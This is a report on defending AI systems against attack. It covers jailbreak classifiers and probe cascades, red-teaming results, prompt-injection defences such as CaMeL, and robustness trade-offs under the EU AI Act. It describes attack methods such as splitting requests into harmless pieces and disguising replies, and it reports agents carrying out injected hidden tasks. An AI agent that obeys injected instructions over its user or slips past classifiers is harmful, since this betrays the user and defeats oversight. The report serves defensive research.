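Sharma and colleagues built a deployable version with smaller classifiers, more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

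The refusal figure represents only 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The increase wasn't statistically significant, and the true increase could be zero or twice as large. It was also more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the average understates the inconvenience to chemistry students and teachers.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four people got past all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out.

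### Reading a reply together with its prompt

Later tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found two general weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or get the model to reply in disguised language that is hard for a classifier to interpret from the reply alone.

Such disguises also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. The large gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce capability less.

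Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. A harmful reply that looks strange but harmless by itself is much easier to recognise alongside the request to disguise it. The new classifier used about 50% more computation than the old pair because a larger model had to read every reply.

### The cost of a cascade

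A classifier cascade reduces this cost by running a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on suspicious cases. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂ and the first passes on a fraction f of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂.

In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33/0.43, or 77%, of the total. Passing on half as many exchanges would save only 0.05, and passing on none would still leave a cost of 0.33.

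The whole system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model, which alone reduced computation threefold.

A cascade's first stage can raise many false alarms, because the second stage checks flagged inputs before the system refuses anything. Its misses are more serious, because an attacker who can reliably fool the cheaper first classifier never reaches the better second one. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches only about 90%. The developer therefore has to set the first threshold low.

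### Linear probes and the ensemble

Using a linear probe as the first stage gives the largest remaining saving, because it adds almost no computation. A linear probe is a small linear classifier, here a logistic regression, whose inputs are activations, the thousands of internal numbers a language model computes as it processes each token. The model has already computed these numbers, so the only extra work is taking their weighted sum. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads 4,096 activations from each of 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

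Training a probe to work while the model is still writing is harder because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for classifying that part correctly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most of the weight in the loss to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm.

They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token doesn't get a whole reply flagged as harmful. Suppose one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2 each. The first token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score of −1.4 gives about 20%.

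On roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of successful attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier that costs far more to run. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the final system combines them in an ensemble, a weighted average of their scores:

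final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the final score is 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% probability of harm. The classifier's score alone would correspond to 27%.

In the system that Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe screened everything and passed about 5.5% to the ensemble for a decision. If the probe requires no computation, the cascade formula gives 0.055 instead of 0.43, which is about the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total overhead at roughly 1% of the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

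The delay is also small for most users. An earlier study of prompt screening, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, notes that a two-stage system delays only the inputs that the first stage passes to the second. Here, that is about 5.5% of exchanges.

### How far false refusals fell

Anthropic describes the change in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures come from different measurements. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, using a constitution about chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that the new system refused, using a constitution that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

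Cunningham and colleagues also measured an updated version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third. Their two-stage cascade without a probe refused even less, 0.036%. Adding the probe saved computation but slightly increased refusals, so both cascades are on the Pareto front.

Nearly all of these refusals are probably false positives. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, ten of which are serious attempts to obtain weapons information, and the safeguard stops nine of the ten. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, it blocks 500 conversations a day, and only nine of them (1.8%) are serious attempts. At 0.38%, it blocks 3,800.

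### How strong is the red-teaming evidence?

Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The expected numbers below, calculated from their results, are what red teamers would have found if each new system had been as vulnerable as the old one.

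| System | Relative computation | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities found | Expected at the old rate | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | – | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 10.6 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe and ensemble | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 3.7 | 0.050% |

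The exchange classifier had less than half the old system's rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are tiny. If the new systems were as vulnerable as the old one, the chance of results at least as favourable as those observed would be about 25% for the exchange classifier and about 15% for the final system.

The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with an expected 18.6, and a difference this large would occur by chance alone about 4% of the time. Reading replies in context probably helps, but the counts can't establish which of the newer systems is the most secure.

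These calculations treat every query as an independent attempt of equal quality, but one skilled person may send thousands of related queries. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half of the questions between campaigns, and the systems protected different Claude models.

Participants found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the same programme had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that matched an unprotected model's level of detail, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools. A prize competition in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. All of these counts come from tests by the developer, which has an interest in the result.

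Grading adds more uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best submissions to their competition earned points by rewording questions into harmless ones or by producing very long answers. They also found a fault that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

### Long inputs

Cunningham and colleagues truncated the exchanges in their probe tests to at most 20,000 tokens, but some services accept a million, enough for several large codebases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied such long inputs at Google DeepMind, using probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

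A simple probe averages its scores over the whole input, so a short harmful request in a long harmless text can have little effect on the result. If 100 tokens score 5 and the other 900,000 score −2, the average is −1.999. Using the highest score instead catches the request, but then a single harmless token that scores too high causes a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million does so by accident, an input of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of a false alarm.

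Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise that averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. One alternative they tested, an attention probe, learns how much weight to give each token in its average. The rewritten attacks in the last column are short requests that another model reworded to make them harder to detect.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Rewritten attacks missed |
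|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Probe using the highest single tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Probe using the highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training the attention probe on long inputs also solved most of the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The window probe did nearly as well after training only on short inputs. Every probe in the table missed more than a third of rewritten attacks, and the full language model missed a fifth. Detectors that read activations can also be attacked, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

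The window probe also raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests. That is more than an operator would want to refuse, so the probe works better as the first stage of a cascade, where it accepts or rejects the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, although the error bars overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

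Kramár and colleagues also report that the cascade used Flash on about 8% of inputs. If every input cost the same to check, the cascade would cost at least 8% as much as using Flash on everything, not 2%. The inputs that reached Flash may have been shorter than average, or the two figures may describe different settings. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

### Training the model and giving it time to reason

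A developer can also train the model itself to resist attacks, which adds no delay when the model runs. This seems to prevent far fewer jailbreaks than separate classifiers do. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red teamers' prompts on several versions of Claude. A version without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and a version with ordinary safety training did so for 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

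*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) had more success with training against prompt injection. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, language models that can use tools such as email or online banking. Each test gives the agent a task from the user and hides a different task in the data it reads. Usefulness under attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes, and attack success is the share of hidden tasks it carries out.

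On the easiest AgentDojo tasks, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had 24.9% usefulness and 4.2% attack success before training. Training it on examples of good behaviour changed these to 31.8% and 0.9%. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced attack success to zero, but also reduced usefulness to 28.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 330 cases, and with no successes in 330, the true rate could still be about 0.9%. A model that completes less than a third of the easiest tasks also isn't much use as an agent, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

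Another option is to let the model reason for longer before it answers, which might help it detect a disguised request or an instruction that came from a web page instead of the user. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI, which found that more reasoning could make models more resistant to attack. Longer reasoning may also improve ordinary answers, so it needn't reduce usefulness.

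Extra reasoning adds delay and computation. At 100 tokens per second, 2,000 more tokens add 20 seconds to an answer. The user has to wait for the reasoning to finish, whereas a probe runs while the model is writing. An operator could reserve the extra reasoning for suspicious requests, but the result would again depend on a first check that uses little computation.

### Restricting what untrusted text can do

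Agents are harder to protect than chatbots because they act on what they read. In the original tests from *AgentDojo* (2024), GPT-4o completed 69.0% of user tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completed 50.1% of them and carried out 47.7% of the attacker's hidden tasks. A weaker model, Command-R+, carried out 1.0% of the hidden tasks, but it completed only 25.4% of user tasks without an attack. The attacks on it may have failed more because it lacked ability than because it resisted them.

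One defence is to scan everything the agent reads for injected instructions. The scan can be quick, but its false alarms may remove information the agent needs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a detector reduced GPT-4o's usefulness under attack from 60.9% to 32.0%. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text raised it to 69.9%, with hardly any delay. But usefulness under attack doesn't measure whether the agent also carried out the attacker's task.

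The benchmark can also make defences look worse than they are. In one test, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's contents. The agent cannot complete that task under any defence, because the amount and the account number are gone.

CaMeL, a system design for agents, limits what injected text can do even if nobody detects it. One language model reads the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a program that sets which tools to use and in what order. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as an amount or a date, but can't use tools. Injected text can therefore give the program a false value but can't add a step. Rules can also block risky uses of a value, such as sending money to an account number that came from an email.

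This separation makes some tasks difficult. If the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email, the first model can't write the program without reading the email. It also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents working together, found that CaMeL needed descriptions of these formats to be reasonably useful. Adding them is a modest, one-time job, but a test without them would understate CaMeL's usefulness.

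*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with other defences. On a selection of existing test cases, no attack succeeded even without a defence, because the agent used a recent model. The comparison therefore used newly generated cases, and the results are below.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Usefulness | Source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.5% | – | – |
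| SecAlign 70B | A model trained to ignore injected instructions | 17.5% | – | None |
| DeBERTa | A small classifier scans the text | 7.5% | 40% | A short scan |
| PromptArmor | A language model finds and removes injections | 7.5% | 90% | An extra model call for each text |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't change the plan | 2.5% | 27.5% | Extra model calls to extract values |

CaMeL had the lowest attack success, but also the lowest usefulness among the three defences whose usefulness the table reports. The percentages fit a test of only 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% would be one successful attack and PromptArmor's 7.5% would be three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in usefulness, about 11 tasks compared with 36, is far too large to be due to chance. SecAlign is hard to compare with the others because it is a separate model rather than an addition to the same agent.

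CaMeL's effect on delay depends on the task. An ordinary agent calls its model again after each tool result, while CaMeL's program can run several tools in a row without calling a model. It needs an extra call whenever the second model has to extract something from untrusted text, so reading 20 emails could take noticeably longer than looking up a calendar entry.

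## Choosing a design and defending the choice

An operator choosing between CaMeL and PromptArmor has to weigh fewer successful attacks against many more unfinished tasks. Most defences for classifiers force a similar choice. In their report for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues conclude that it may not be possible to maximise accuracy, robustness, explainability, privacy and fairness together, and that in most cases no trade-off is mathematically best. Each organisation has to set its own priorities for each system and use. The report doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends too much on the application.

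In the talk *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, the report's lead author, Vassilev (2025), calls it "impossible" to maximise all these attributes at once. This is stronger than the report's "may not", which fits the evidence better. Tsipras and colleagues proved their limit for one constructed problem. Adversarial training can also make a network's gradients easier to read, so robustness and interpretability don't always conflict.

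Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to measure the attributes together and compare defences on a Pareto plot, but the plot can't rank two designs that are each better on one axis. Bunzel declines to combine clean and robust accuracy into a single score because doing so hides information. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but an operator has to choose one model, and any choice implies some weighting of the two. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, warn that developers may settle such conflicts haphazardly, by letting one principle override the others.

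### A decision procedure

1. Set hard limits on delay, running cost and clean accuracy, and reject any design that breaks one.
2. Discard dominated designs, using each model's robust accuracy under the strongest attack tried.
3. Estimate the expected loss of each remaining design from ordinary errors, successful attacks and running costs.
4. Change the guesses behind the estimate and see whether the choice changes.

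The team should check each design against the limits before scoring it with a loss formula, because the formula lets a gain on one measure offset any failure on another. For example, a face-recognition gate that takes 15 seconds per person is useless however robust it is. The team should also set the limits before it sees the results, or it may loosen one to keep a design it favours.

An accuracy limit may need to apply to each group of users separately. Sanderson and colleagues cite evidence that making a model robust to attack can widen differences in accuracy between groups, even when the training data are balanced.

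### Expected loss and the break-even attack share

Let r be the share of inputs that are attacks, A the clean accuracy and R the robust accuracy. Let E be the cost of an ordinary error, S the cost of a successful attack and K the running cost per input. The expected loss per input is

(1 − r)(1 − A) × E + r(1 − R) × S + K.

Take the defended CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The alternative is an undefended model with 99.5% clean accuracy that fails under every attack. The defended model is 5.9 points worse on ordinary inputs and 75.28 points better on attacked ones. If running costs are equal, the two models have the same expected loss when

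(1 − r) × 0.059 × E = r × 0.7528 × S.

If all errors are equally harmful, the break-even share of attacks among inputs, r, is 0.059/(0.059 + 0.7528), or about 7.3%. Below that share, the undefended model is the better choice. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, r falls to about 0.08%, or roughly one input in 1,300.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks. The undefended model makes about 50 ordinary errors and misses all 100 attacks, while the defended model makes about 634 ordinary errors and misses about 25 attacks. If a missed attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the undefended model's loss is about 150 units and the defended model's is about 658. If a missed attack does 100 times as much harm, the losses are about 10,050 and 3,106, so the defended model is better.

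Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, derived the equal-cost rule, in which the break-even share is the accuracy gap divided by the sum of the accuracy and robustness gaps. That share was about 17% for an early adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and about 10% for a group of later ones. They suggest that attackers may realistically control as little as 1% of inputs, in which case a rational operator might leave the model undefended. That conclusion assumes that all errors cost the same, which they acknowledge is open to question. At a cost ratio of 100, an attack share of 1% is more than ten times the break-even share in the example above.

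Running costs raise the threshold. If the defended model costs K′ more per input than the undefended one, the break-even share becomes

(0.059 × E + K′) / (0.059 × E + 0.7528 × S).

The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even share, equal costs | Break-even share, attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 0.08% |
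| Robust accuracy is 73.10%, the lower figure in RobustBench's model list | 7.5% | 0.08% |
| The undefended alternative is 96.0% accurate | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| The defence adds 1% of the cost of an ordinary error to each input | 8.5% | 0.09% |
| The defence adds 10% of the cost of an ordinary error to each input | 19.6% | 0.21% |
| The defence helps against only a quarter of attacks | 23.9% | 0.31% |

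The two-point dispute over this model's robust accuracy hardly affects the decision. The choice of undefended alternative, which Bunzel's comparison showed to be uncertain, affects it much more. The cost ratio affects it most and is often the hardest number to estimate. A team should therefore work out the ratio at which its decision would change, then ask whether the true ratio could be on the other side.

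A design can be on the Pareto front but never have the lowest expected loss. Suppose three designs have clean accuracies of 96%, 92% and 90%, and robust accuracies of 20%, 40% and 70%, respectively. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. But if all errors count equally, the first is best when attacks make up less than 10.7% of inputs and the third is best above that, so the second is never best. Samsinger and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained with four settings of a faster form of adversarial training. One setting was best when attacks made up between about 10% and 30% of inputs, another was best above 30%, and the other two were never best.

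### When attackers respond

The formula treats the attack share as fixed, but attackers decide whether to attack. In the model of Samsinger and colleagues, an attack pays if its chance of success is greater than

(cost of an attempt + penalty for failure) / (reward for success + penalty for failure).

Suppose an attempt costs £1, success brings £100 and failure has no penalty. Attacking pays whenever the chance of success is above 1%. The defended model in the example fails under 24.7% of attacks, so attackers still have reason to try, even though it stops many attacks. If a failed attempt also loses the attacker an account worth £50, the threshold rises to 51/150, or 34%, and attacking pays only against the undefended model.

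The operator of the defended model will then see almost no attacks and may conclude that the defence is unnecessary. If the operator removes it, the attacks will return. The formula should therefore use the attack share expected without the defence, and the logs of a defended system are poor evidence of that share.

Attackers who face no penalty for failing can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 24.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 76%. Robust accuracy measures the outcome for one attacked input, so it can greatly overstate the protection against an attacker who needs only one success and can choose among many inputs.

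Attackers may also switch to a different kind of perturbation. A network trained against small changes to every pixel may have little resistance to a sticker that completely changes one area. If the defence resists only a quarter of attacks, the break-even share at equal costs more than triples, as the table shows. If all attackers switch to a kind it doesn't resist, the operator loses clean accuracy for no benefit. A team should therefore measure robust accuracy for each plausible kind of attack and repeat the calculation with the worst figure rather than the average, because attackers may notice which kind works best and switch to it.

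### Measures outside the model

An operator can also reduce the expected loss without changing the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that most defences are unproven and that theoretical limits apply to all of them. They still consider adversarial testing before release useful, because it can block enough attacks that the remaining ones are too difficult for many attackers. But they suggest that organisations facing serious risks may need further measures.

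Restricting permissions limits the damage from a successful attack. Suppose one fraudulent transfer could lose a payment system 100 times as much money as an ordinary error. If the operator caps automatic transfers so that a fraudulent one loses no more than an ordinary error, the break-even attack share in the example rises from 0.08% to 7.3%. The undefended model might then be the better choice. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues describe systems that, like CaMeL, are designed assuming that prompt injection will sometimes succeed.

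Rate limits make repeated attempts slower and more expensive. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Game for NextG Signal Classification* (2022) models an attacker of radio-signal classifiers and a defender who can adjust the strength of its defence. As attacking becomes more expensive, the attacker attacks less often at equilibrium and the defender chooses a weaker defence. Raising the attacker's costs can therefore partly replace a defence that lowers accuracy, provided the limit affects attackers more than honest users.

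Human review can catch both ordinary errors and attacks, but it takes time and money. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of human involvement. A physician who reviews a suggested diagnosis before deciding is "in the loop", while an operator who watches an autonomous vehicle remotely and steps in only during emergencies is "on the loop". They also point out that reviewing individual decisions is often impossible or undesirable.

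### A malware filter with a one-millisecond limit

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a malware filter scans a million files a day, and each file must open without a noticeable wait. The operator allows one millisecond per file and will block at most 0.2% of harmless files. "Disguised" malware is malware that its author has altered to evade the filter.

| Design | Time per file | Harmless files blocked | Ordinary malware missed | Disguised malware missed |
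|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.2 ms | 0.05% | 1% | 90% |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.2 ms | 0.10% | 2% | 40% |
| Mixture of two networks | 0.4 ms | 0.12% | 2% | 45% |
| Smoothing with 100 copies | 20 ms | 0.10% | 3% | 30% |

Smoothing breaks the time limit. The adversarially trained network dominates the mixture, which leaves two designs.

The operator guesses that the million files each day include 9,900 ordinary malicious files and 100 disguised ones. It estimates that a false alarm costs £2 and a missed malicious file costs £500. The ordinary network would cost the operator £990 a day from false alarms, £49,500 from ordinary malware and £45,000 from disguised malware, for a total of £95,490. The adversarially trained network would cost £1,980, £99,000 and £20,000 in the same three categories, for a total of £120,980. On these guesses, the ordinary network is the better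 choice.

But the choice changes if there are more than about 202 disguised files a day, which is only twice the guess. If disguised malware does ten times as much harm as the ordinary kind, as it might if skilled attackers use it against selected victims, the break-even point falls to about 20 files a day. Raising the harm from all missed malware tenfold hardly matters, because it raises the losses from both kinds together. The operator should therefore focus on estimating how much disguised malware there is and what it does. For example, it could run a slower analysis overnight on a random tenth of the files that passed. If that analysis finds everything, it should turn up about 9 disguised files a night that the ordinary network missed if the guess is right, and 18 if the true number is 200.

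If the filter runs on customers' computers, a malware author can get a copy, test variants in private and release only one that passes, which removes most of the benefit of adversarial training. Running the filter on the operator's servers would let the operator limit queries, but sending each file over a network would usually take far longer than a millisecond. A practical compromise is to keep the fast filter on the customer's computer and send suspicious files to a slower check, as in a classifier cascade.

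### A medical image reader with a human reviewer

A hospital that uses a model to suggest diagnoses from scans has different limits. Suppose it reads 100,000 scans a year and can wait ten minutes for each result. Even a smoothing certificate, which took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image, would be fast enough, although the smoothed model would still have to meet the accuracy limit.

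Suppose a standard network is right on 94% of scans and an adversarially trained one on 90%. A radiologist reviews every suggestion and catches 80% of the errors not caused by an attack. Over 100,000 scans a year, 1,200 of these errors get past the radiologist with the standard network and 2,000 with the adversarially trained one.

Now suppose someone alters 50 scans a year, perhaps to support false insurance claims. The ordinary network is wrong on all 50 and the robust one on 15. The radiologist catches only half of these errors, because the attacker can choose a plausible wrong diagnosis. The robust network prevents an average of 17.5 successful attacks a year but lets through 800 more ordinary errors. It is worth using only if a successful attack does at least 46 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, which seems unlikely when an ordinary mistake could be a missed cancer.

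This result is less fragile than the malware filter's. If successful attacks and ordinary errors do equal harm, the number of altered scans would have to rise from 50 to nearly 2,300 before the robust network became the better choice. The result also depends on the reviewer's skill. If the radiologist catches 95% of ordinary errors but still only half of the attacks, the robust network's extra errors do less harm, and it becomes the better choice once a successful attack does about 11 times as much harm as an ordinary error. The hospital should plant known errors of each kind to measure how often reviewers catch them, since people may trust a suggestion too readily when it comes with a convincing explanation.

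The hospital also has a better way to stop this attack, which is to have the scanner add a digital signature to each image. Software can then detect later changes to the file, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. This doesn't protect against someone who controls the scanner, but it removes the easiest way to carry out the attack.

The assumed loss of four points may be wrong, because medical datasets are often small and Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes raises clean accuracy when examples are few. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to reduced overfitting. If the hospital finds that the robust network is at least as accurate on ordinary scans and needs no more computation, the robust network dominates the ordinary one and the hospital can skip the loss calculation.

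### How practitioners choose

Studies of practitioners suggest that many teams never make this comparison. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these studies. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 participants and concluded that practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats and put functionality first. Bieringer and colleagues studied small companies and found that some practitioners considered attacks on models important, while others didn't know about them or weren't concerned. Many also confused these attacks with ordinary security problems.

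Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and found that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning alone was not. The evidence for this difference is weak, though the difference is plausible. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two measures of security background, and 0.101 and 0.056 for the two measures of machine learning background. With 12 people, the gap between 0.035 and 0.056 means very little. The researchers ran six such tests, and a standard correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither security result would meet. Recruiting some participants at a cybersecurity conference may also have biased the sample.

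These studies measure awareness and skills more than actual decisions. A team that leaves its model undefended may not know about the threat, or it may have correctly judged that attacks are rare. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) discusses another explanation, that existing defences are often hard to use because they are difficult to integrate, reduce performance, add delay or cost, or require changes to hardware and working practices. A loss calculation that counts only computation leaves out much of this, so a team should add the one-off cost of integration, spread over the number of inputs it expects to process. The paper also cites a suggestion that companies may already use some unpublished defences against model copying, so the academic literature may understate what they do.

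Regulation can change these decisions. Vassilev and colleagues note that in fields such as avionics and cryptography, developers use formal verification mainly where regulations require it, because it is so expensive.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, those that could seriously affect safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design such systems for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must list the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems should also withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies. Security measures must suit the risks and circumstances and, where appropriate, address poisoned data or models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

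*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in the article, six of which concern risks specific to AI. One such risk is a feedback loop in which a system's outputs reinforce its own bias. Article 13 also requires the instructions to include information about robustness and cybersecurity, such as metrics, and about their limitations, according to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024). A provider that reports only clean accuracy would therefore probably not meet this requirement.

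Article 15 doesn't specify a minimum robust accuracy or a perturbation budget. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the law doesn't define robustness precisely enough, and that it is uncertain how much detail the technical standards will add. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in these provisions.

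Because the article requires an appropriate level, a provider will have to justify the level it chose. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is close to how the expected-loss formula measures attacks. But a company's own loss is the wrong measure here. If a wrong diagnosis costs the provider £1,000 in refunds and damages the patient's health, the calculation has to count the harm to the patient. The provider could give a regulator a written record to check, covering the threat model, the rejected designs, the cost estimates and the guesses that could reverse the choice if they are wrong. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept an undefended model on that basis.

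The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, gave providers more time to meet the Act's high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The law firm Cooley says the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. A medical image reader that counts as a regulated medical device would probably come under the 2028 date, while an ordinary malware filter is probably not a high-risk system.
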